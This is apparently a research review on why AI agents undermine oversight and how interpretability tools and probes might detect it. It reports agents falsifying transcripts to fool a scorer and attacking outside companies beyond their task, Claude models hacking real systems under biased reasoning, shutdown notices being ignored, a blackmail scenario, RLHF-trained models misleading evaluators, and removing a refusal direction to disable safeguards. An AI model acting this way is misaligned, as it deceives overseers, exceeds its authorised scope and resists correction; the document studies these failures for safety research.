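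The agents' interest in the scorer rested on a mistake. They had found a way to work out their flags within hours. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI was not using such a check, so they could have just submitted their flags, but they spent days trying to fool the scorer they imagined. Since there was no actual check to trigger a learned habit, any explanation of this effort has to refer to the agents' belief that there was one.

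It is harder to say whether the agents were trying to defeat their overseer as such. When a scorer decides whether a task has succeeded, fooling the scorer is nearly the same as completing the task. In every case investigators saw of an agent writing about altering its transcript, the agent wanted to trick the automated scorer, not a person. The agents also reasoned often about getting past automated security checks, but rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people. In the clearest examples, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes.

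People can lose oversight of agents that are hardly thinking about people. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on the agents' transcripts for their investigation, and a falsified transcript misleads a human reader as well as a scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that an agent had falsified. All the falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

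The incident also suggests that a clear constraint may not be enough. The instructions limited the agents to the specified weakness, and the agents often acknowledged that attacking another company was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and a few limited what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Some thought reporting the problem wasn't their task, while others saw no easy way to report it.

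The agents' apparent altruism was not clearly task-driven, because some kept working on cheats that could no longer help them with their own tasks. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The investigation's scope did not include establishing whether this was the cause or, more broadly, how training had produced the behaviour. About 95% of the agents were instances of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so their motives may not be typical.

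The table has other limitations. The investigators did not have time to check its classifications carefully. They did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also could not run new experiments on the main model. The table therefore records the agents' written reasons as another AI interpreted them.

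### When the stated reason is not the real one

A model's stated reason for an action may not be its actual motive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

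Researchers at Anthropic tested the stated reason for Claude Mythos 5's attack, which was that it thought the systems were simulated. They restarted the model partway through an incident, changed the evidence in front of it and observed whether it acted differently. This resembles the behavioural test of intent proposed by Ward and colleagues. If the stated reason were true, clearer signs that the systems were real should have made the model stop. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

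Other results also suggest that the belief served as a justification. During the incident, Mythos 5 sometimes said that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Evidence from the model's activations was weaker and suggested only that the model might have overstated its confidence in some statements.

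Claude Opus 4.7 behaved differently under the same kind of test. It had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. So its assumption about permission seems to have been a real reason for its actions, even though it had barely tried to check it.

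Anthropic attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had earlier called the first "motivated reasoning". The company found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. In one incident, the model broke into outside systems only after it had tried and failed to abort its task. A model determined to keep running would probably not have tried to abort.

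The problem is less common in newer models but has not disappeared. In a simulated exercise based on these incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

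No one intervened while the Claude models were working, so these incidents are not direct evidence about shutdown. But biased reasoning could affect how a model interprets a stop message. Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that its shutdown notice was part of a puzzle. Gemini may sincerely have found the notice odd, or favoured the interpretation that let it finish its task. The DeepMind study can't distinguish these possibilities. An experiment like Anthropic's could, by making the notice look steadily more genuine and checking when Gemini complied.

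If the interpretation was biased, the resistance would be hard to find in Gemini's reasoning. The model would not need a plan to prevent a correction, because the bias would have led it to conclude that no real correction was coming.

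## Are learned habits spread through a network or concentrated in a few directions?

A model could resist correction because of biased reasoning that never states a plan, or because of a habit, which needs no reasoning. In both cases an investigator would have to look for the cause in the model's activations. That search is fairly easy if one mechanism produces the behaviour and hard if many small ones do, as with the ten heuristics in the earlier toy calculation. The best evidence about which case to expect comes from other behaviours that language models have learned, such as refusing requests and doing arithmetic.

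### Adding and removing a direction

Refusal is the best-studied case of a trained response with a compact cause. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just after each instruction ended. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

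$$r = \bar{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{x}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They calculated a vector like this for every layer and each position between the instruction and the reply. They then used separate examples to choose the vector that best controlled refusal.

There are two ways to test such a direction. Adding it to the activations for a harmless request shows whether it is enough to cause a refusal. Removing it from the activations for a harmful request shows whether refusal depends on it. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the two operations are

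$$\text{add: } x' = x + r \qquad\qquad \text{remove: } x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer but removed it at every layer, so that no part of the model could use it. After the removal, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

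These results show that refusal depends on a single direction, but not that it originates in one part of the model. Many components could each contribute a little to that direction, as with the ten heuristics, and removing it at every layer would block all their contributions at once.

It is also unclear how much of the refusal mechanism chat training created. Other researchers have found that models already refuse fairly often before this training, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in these earlier models. Chat training may therefore have strengthened a mechanism that already existed. A habit of ignoring stop messages might have no such precursor, in which case comparing it to refusal would overstate how concentrated it is likely to be.

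### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests with missing information and questions that assume the model has a body. They compared the directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0.

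Adding any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect. In Gemma 2, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on prompts the model should refuse and at least 93% on harmless ones. The style of the refusals varied by direction. One direction made the model stress that it wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions gave a different picture. The table shows how many refusals of harmful prompts disappeared.

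| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Geometry may explain part of the contrast. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of *c*. Adding an amount α of the first also moves the activations by α*c* along the second, but removing the first still leaves the second with

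$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

of its length. If *c* is 0.5, adding the wrong direction gives half the intended push, which a stronger dose can make up for. Removing the wrong direction leaves 87% of the right one in place, and there is no stronger dose of removal. Adding is therefore the more forgiving test, and a successful addition is weaker evidence that the investigator has found the direction the model uses.

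Joad and colleagues also examined refusal with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries. They found a small core of entries that were active in many kinds of refusal, and a longer tail specific to particular subjects or styles. A direction built from only ten entries made the models refuse, while random entries had much weaker effects. Other researchers have found refusal entries that become active only when earlier ones are suppressed, so removing components one at a time could understate the refusal mechanism too.

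If resistance has a similar structure, the choice of examples will matter a great deal. A direction calculated only from examples with stop messages might not affect an agent's habit of copying locked files, even if that habit shares a core with resistance to being stopped. A mixture of examples would be more likely to reveal what the two habits share, but only if the investigator thought to include both.

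### Shared directions behind broad misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It resembles resistance to oversight more closely than refusal does, because nobody trained the model directly on most of the resulting behaviour.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the researchers gave the name "toxic persona" to the dictionary entry that most effectively steered a model towards misalignment. The training documents that activated it most strongly contained quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to prompts meant to change the model's idea of which character it was playing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related entries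 in four open models. Strengthening a single entry made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models to almost normal rates.

Several models can also share a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Removing one direction at every layer cut this to 0.25%. The fine-tuning had trained a small set of added weights, and removing the direction from only those weights' contribution cut the rate only to 13%. The source of the behaviour was therefore less concentrated than the direction it passed through. The added weights seem to have mostly produced something else, which the rest of the model then converted into the shared direction.

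Studies of the models' components give similar evidence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three separate fine-tunes of one small Qwen model and ranked their *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text. Three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tune. Activations from those heads in one model could partly substitute for those in another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training shifted a model's activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts.

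This is good evidence that training on one narrow behaviour can change a model through a small number of directions. It is less certain whether ordinary training does the same. The models in the shared-direction experiment all started from one released model, so their similarity may be largely due to that common origin. Their added weights were also *low-rank*, meaning that each update could change the activations in only a limited number of directions, which may itself favour a compact result. Long reinforcement learning on thousands of different tasks doesn't have this restriction. Villains are also common in the text that models learn from, so fine-tuning can draw on an existing character, while there may be nothing comparable for a habit of opening the next file after a stop message.

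### Steering answers about shutdown

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, a September 2026 study, tried to apply these methods to shutdown. It gave a very small language model written scenarios, each with two possible answers. KEEP left a process running and STOP accepted its shutdown. The process was Qwen itself in half of the shutdown scenarios and something else in the other half. An equal number of scenarios involved no shutdown. The study presented every scenario twice, once with each answer order.

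The study did not obtain its direction by comparing two sets of activations. It calculated how a small change in the activations at layer 10 would affect the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, and averaged the result over 24 training scenarios. If *z* is the score of an answer and *h* the activations, the direction *v* is the average of

$$g = \nabla_h\,(z_{\text{KEEP}} - z_{\text{STOP}})$$

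scaled to length 1. Moving against *v* should favour STOP. A classifier first decided whether a scenario concerned a shutdown. If it did and the model preferred KEEP, the procedure tried five strengths in turn, from 1% to 20% of the length of the activations. It accepted the weakest one that changed the answer to STOP without moving much probability away from the two valid answers.

On scenarios held back for testing, the classifier recognised 72 of 96 shutdowns and raised 8 false alarms on the 96 other scenarios. Without steering, Qwen answered KEEP in 84 presentations of the recognised shutdowns. Steering changed 2 of these answers to STOP, which raised the total number of STOP answers from 76 to 78 out of 192. None of the 192 answers about other subjects changed.

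Both successes came from scenarios about shutting down Qwen, and in both the model had already chosen STOP when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Steering may therefore have corrected a preference for one answer position. The experiment also didn't test a random direction with the same five attempts, so it is hard to know how much of this small effect comes from the learned direction.

The procedure changed only one layer, at one position in the text and within a chosen range of strengths, so its failures don't establish that Qwen's preference for KEEP is spread through the network. The study suggests that one direction may not capture every form of the behaviour, but the failures could also mean that the changes were too weak. The classifier detected the subject of shutdown, which is much easier to detect than resistance to it.

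The study treats a KEEP answer as a preference within the test, not as evidence of a motive, an intention or a wish to survive. The model only favoured one letter over another, and did not stop any real process or keep one running. Even a direction that reliably reversed these answers would not be evidence of a motive, because the calculation finds whichever change in the activations most affects the answer. It would produce a direction for any model, regardless of why the model answered as it did.

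### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Arithmetic is the leading example of a scattered skill. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argued that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method. Individual neurons respond to particular patterns in the numbers and promote certain answers. One neuron they list mainly promotes "5", "005" and "05". When a model adds 27 and 38, some neurons might promote answers in the sixties and others answers ending in 5, so 65 would score highest even though no neuron computed the sum.

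A habit built like this would have no single part for an investigator to point to, but the arithmetic heuristics could still be found. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a follow-up to this work, describes the neurons as a sparse subset, mostly in the middle and later layers. Disabling them as a group severely damages a model's arithmetic while leaving many of its other abilities fairly intact. However, the researchers had a large advantage because they could generate as many arithmetic problems as they liked and knew every answer. Someone looking for heuristics that produce resistance would first have to know which situations trigger them.

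*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives a rival, more orderly account of the same skill. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as positions on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The models add two numbers by combining their positions, much like turning a clock hand by the first amount and then by the second. The helix also accounted for the activity of many components, including individual neurons.

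The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds to one angle of the helix would activate on numbers at regular intervals, such as those ending in 5, and someone who examined only that neuron might well describe it as a heuristic. If this possible reconciliation is right, ten heuristics found in an agent could be ten views of one mechanism, and an investigator who failed to find a single part would have failed partly because of how they looked.

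### What feature dictionaries leave out

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search for habits without deciding in advance what to look for. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these autoencoders learn directions that reconstruct a model's activations. The search could still miss a habit if it lay in the part of the activations that those directions fail to reconstruct.

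That part is larger than the usual scores imply, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In some models, one direction has such large values that it accounts for nearly all of the variance, the statistical measure of how much activations vary. A dictionary can get an excellent score by reproducing that direction and doing much worse on everything else, which the researchers call the content. If *w* is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the content is larger than the reported fraction by a factor of about

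$$\frac{1}{1-w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B this factor is roughly 890, so a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. The dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content unexplained. Across the models tested, standard dictionaries that used 64 entries at a time left between 12% and 33% of the content unexplained. A modified method reduced this error by about a third in Qwen, which would still leave about 22% unexplained, and by less than 5% in the other models.

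A dictionary that leaves a third of the variance in a model's activations unexplained cannot be assumed to list everything in the model. That third does not necessarily correspond to a third of the model's habits, because variance measures how much the activations change, not how much that change affects behaviour. The unexplained part could be mostly noise, or it could contain a small signal that determines whether an agent obeys a stop message.

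### A workspace made of words

Anthropic's Claude models provide an example of a small share of the variance having large effects. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the contents that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. They borrowed the idea of a *global workspace* from neuroscience. In that theory, the brain does most of its work in separate specialised processes, and a small part of the results enters a shared space where many other processes can use it.

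To find an equivalent in Claude, they measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the current position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to say a word from its use in one particular sentence. The result is a matrix *J* for each layer. Combined with *W*, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for words, it gives a reading of any activation *h*:

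$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(Jh)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns them into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that *h* tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word, or part of a word, has its own direction. The *J-space* consists of the activations that are combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It holds meaningful content only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

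Unspoken steps of reasoning pass through this space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space although the model never wrote it. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues ran 90 similar tests, using directions for the unspoken step that they had found without the lens. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part produced the expected new answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the outside part, which held most of the variance. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the swap from affecting the J-space indirectly.

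Other processing does not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Claude's response after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still continues in Spanish |
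| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still notices an inserted French sentence |

The word "Spanish" was in the J-space during all four tasks, but only the first two depended on it. In another experiment, Claude had to start new lines at the right width, which requires tracking line length. No number appeared in the J-space during this task, but when the researchers asked Claude for the length, the number appeared, and altering it changed Claude's answer.

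The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for words Claude was about to say. In the strongest version, Claude lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. It could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

### Would a habit run outside the workspace?

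Gurnee and colleagues show that some routine processing bypasses the J-space. They suggest that a misaligned behaviour might do the same if training had reinforced it until it became a fixed circuit. They did not test such a behaviour, but the inference seems reasonable for the habitual agent, whose response to a stop message is more like starting a new line at the right width than working out how many legs a spider has. However, the agent still has to decide which file to open next, and that choice may need the J-space even if ignoring the message does not.

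But some of their own results show that a disposition learned in training can leave traces in the J-space. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its J-space, although nothing in the requests or its visible behaviour suggested deceit. These words almost never appeared in the J-space of a comparison model.

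But this model was first trained on documents that described the cheating, and the traces were already strong before reinforcement learning made them stronger. A model that was only rewarded for continuing past stop messages might never have learned to describe what it was doing, so it is hard to say whether it would leave similar traces.

An investigator could use these swaps to run the test proposed earlier, which alters what an agent represents about its own shutdown. If "shutdown" appears in the agent's J-space when it reads a stop message, the investigator could replace it with the name of a harmless event. If the agent's habit bypasses the workspace, its behavior should stay the same.

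A failed swap would be hard to interpret, though. The lens can only identify concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which may be a word or part of one. In a test of whether different processes could all use the same swapped word, swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and they worked especially poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may not capture how the model represents them. Similarly, if an agent kept ignoring stop messages after a swap, the habit might operate outside the workspace, or the lens might not capture how the model represents it.

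A habit outside the workspace could still depend on a single direction, even one with no word attached to it. An investigator might find that direction by comparing average activations from runs in which the agent obeys with those from runs in which it doesn't. The hardest habit to find would be one that bypasses the workspace and has no common direction until just before the agent acts. The evidence does not rule out such a habit, but neither refusal nor emergent misalignment seems to work that way.

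### Control without adversarial content

Even a very successful search might find only what controls a behaviour, not the reason for it. The refusal direction made Gemma warn people about yoga, which is not evidence that the model had discovered a danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes more direct evidence from Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness while the model was reading a request and a different one for refusal afterwards. Some prompts that stopped a model from refusing left its representation of the harm in place, so the direction that controlled refusal was not the one that carried the judgment behind it.

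Adversarial content can also be present without adversarial behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before it replied, its J-space contained "leverage", "survival" and "shutdown", but it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. Its J-space also contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

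An investigator could calculate a direction for each of the three report-writing agents by comparing runs in which it ignores a stop message with runs in which it complies. Removing that direction might make any of the agents stop, whatever its reason for ignoring the message. The researchers who identified the toxic persona worked out what it represented by steering the model, reading what it then wrote, and examining the texts and prompts that activated the persona. An overseer would need similar evidence to learn whether an agent had been reasoning about the shutdown.

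## Do detectors built for deliberate misbehaviour catch the kind nobody planned?

A model can weaken oversight without disobeying any instructions. If the person checking its work approves a wrong answer, nobody corrects the mistake. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported that RLHF, a common training method, made two models better at getting people to approve wrong answers, and that a probe which had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately corrupted model failed to detect this behaviour. The models were small even for 2024, and a re-examination published in 2026 found serious faults in part of the experiment. The study is still useful because it tested one kind of detector on both planted and unplanned misbehaviour, and the possible reasons for the detector's failure also apply to newer detectors.

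### Training for approval

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Paying people to rate every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. An answer can earn a high reward without being correct, either because the reward model predicts the ratings badly or because people rate wrong answers highly.

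Wen and colleagues trained two models with about 7 billion weights each. One, built on Meta's Llama 2, answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained it once with a *task-specific* reward model, trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments, and once with a *general* one, trained on data from a public site where users compare chatbots' replies. The other model, built on DeepSeek-Coder, solved programming problems. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for this task. They observed that people typically checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The full benchmark has 34 tests per problem on average.

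Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run the code.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
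| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training, if at all. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators caught about 70 of every 100 of these incorrect programs before the training and 52 afterwards. They therefore lost about a quarter of their opportunities to correct the model, which counts as resistance regardless of the cause.

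After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of these tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference.

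The programming model could learn this without representing an evaluator, and it never encountered one in training. Any program that passed two easy tests earned full reward, whatever its other faults. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward caused the misleading behaviour.

### A near-perfect score and a near-random one

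Researchers usually measure a detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}})$$

Suppose a detector gives two faulty programs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a faulty program with a sound one, and the faulty program has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector that ranks most pairs the wrong way round has an AUROC below 0.5.

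Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues had tested on a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The original probe needed only two training examples. In both, somebody asked whether the assistant was a helpful AI. It answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations gives a direction, and the score of a later response with activations *h* depends on how far *h* lies along it:

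$$s = h \cdot (h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}})$$

This simple method reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues tried to improve it by replacing the direction with a small neural network and searching over many training settings. They reported the best result from that search, which usually makes a detector look better than it is. The network still worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own model it did little better than random guessing.

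They concluded that success on planted misbehaviour is poor evidence that a detector will work on misbehaviour that arises by itself. This seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that probes detect plans and miss habits. Smith and colleagues point out that a sleeper agent may only be executing a conditioned reflex, without any strategy, in which case the probe detected the sleeper agent's habit and missed a different one.

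The sleeper agent's misbehaviour may have been easier to detect. A trigger switches the model between two ways of working, and a probe can succeed by detecting the switch. The model that Wen and colleagues trained had no trigger. It may have written every program in the same dense style, whether or not the program worked. A probe that measured this style perfectly would give similar scores to working and broken programs, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

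### Models that could not have known

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran part of the experiment from its published code. They found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average story has about 5,000. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified about 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received no story.

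In those circumstances the model could learn to sound right, though it could hardly learn to answer correctly. In the re-runs it chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full stories. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they also prompted to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They corrected only this one setting and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the corrected model would mislead people.

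Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that popular training software often shortens its inputs and that real evaluators rarely have time to check a long text. They also regard intention as a matter of degree and still describe the result as unintended. The point about evaluators has some merit, but their own evaluators did have the story, and people's lack of time doesn't justify hiding it from the model.

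A fault in training code can also cause misbehaviour that nobody planned. For detection by probes, it matters more that the model could seldom have known its answers were wrong, because no detector can find knowledge the model doesn't have.

This criticism applies less to the programming results. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. Even with a complete description, though, a model of this size can write a faulty program without detecting the fault.

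### How to find out why a probe failed

Labels can also keep a detector's score close to chance. A probe test that counts every incorrect program as bad includes ordinary mistakes of the kind the model made before RLHF. Suppose only a fraction *f* of the incorrect programs involve some internal state connected with misleading people, and a detector always recognises that state but otherwise has to guess. Its score would be

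$$\text{AUROC} = f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

RLHF led evaluators to approve 18.3 percentage points more of the wrong programs. If the special state were present only in those additional programs, a perfect detector of it would score just 0.59.

The probe's training examples are another likely cause of the failure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that they can badly mislead an investigator. In each round of the experiment, a language model received a secret value, 0 or 1. Jayabahu rewarded the model for telling an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. He trained a probe to recover the true value on rounds with allies, then tested it on rounds with rivals. For a model that always lied to rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, so it ranked nearly every pair of 0 and 1 rounds in the wrong order.

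The model hadn't lost track of the truth. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are the same, so the training examples don't determine which of the two the probe has learned. With rivals they are opposites, and therefore

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

The probe that scored 0.006 as a detector of truth scored 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. When Jayabahu added labelled rounds with rivals to the training examples, a new probe scored 1.000. The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may only have detected a retained copy of it.

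Jayabahu's result shows that a probe can fail even when the information is easy to recover. It doesn't explain the near-random score Wen and colleagues found, because a probe that learned the opposite of the truth would score well below 0.5. A probe whose two training examples were about being a helpful AI may have learned something unrelated to faulty code.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) lists four reasons why deception probes that do well on benchmarks might fail elsewhere. Something may mask the signal, or the probe may use one direction when it needs several to capture the signal. The probe may also have learned something that accompanies deception rather than deception itself, or its training examples may have been too narrow. The programming experiment suggests a fifth possible reason, which is that the model had no internal signal that it was wrong.

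A better experiment would start with a more capable model and complete problem descriptions. The researchers would ask the model, in a fresh session, to check its own programs, and they would keep only the faulty ones that it recognises as faulty. They would pair each with a correct program by the same model for the same problem, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising hard problems. They would then test both the original probe and a new one, trained on other such pairs, on these pairs.

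| Why the original probe failed | Original probe on mistakes the model recognises | New probe trained on the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not know its programs were wrong | Improves | Succeeds |
| The probe learned from unsuitable examples | Still fails | Succeeds |
| No state that a probe can read marks the mistakes | Still fails | Fails |

The last row would be the best evidence for a missing representation, though not proof. A more complicated probe might find a state that takes several directions to represent. Also, a model that recognises a mistake when asked may not have represented it while writing.

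Success with the new probe would show only that the model detects its own mistakes, as an honest but imperfect programmer also does. To look for reasoning about evaluators, the researchers would have to compare wrong programs that evaluators approved with wrong programs they caught. If some internal state predicted approval, the researchers could alter it and see whether the model began to write more readable code. They would also need to run the comparison on the model from before RLHF, because a style that appears in every program the later model writes can be detected only by comparing the two models.

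### Liars under instruction

Probes do much better on models that have been told to deceive or given a role that calls for it. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained probes on contrasting honest and dishonest instructions. Jayabahu reports that these probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. In one setting used in such studies, a model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip and then has to report to its manager.

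*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested probes on language models playing a party game in which two hidden impostors try to kill five crewmates without being identified. The models received only the rules, with no examples of deception or suggestions for how to lie. One probe, trained on honest and dishonest examples unrelated to the game, scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception on Microsoft's Phi-4.

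The probes successfully recognised deception in a new setting. But the deception label was closely correlated with the role of impostor, and players are told their roles. A probe that detected a model playing the villain would do nearly as well as one that detected deceptive intent. The same probes did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. As in the programming experiment, the wrong answers there do not come from an instruction to be dishonest.

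Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also searched a dictionary of features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature described as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, while one described as covering "contexts involving deception" scored 0.182. Several others with plausible descriptions scored exactly 0.5. A feature's description is therefore a poor guide to whether it will detect anything. Steering with the best features did not make impostors more honest. They behaved as before or, at higher strengths, produced nonsense. The best features detected impostors well, but that is not evidence that the model used them to deceive.

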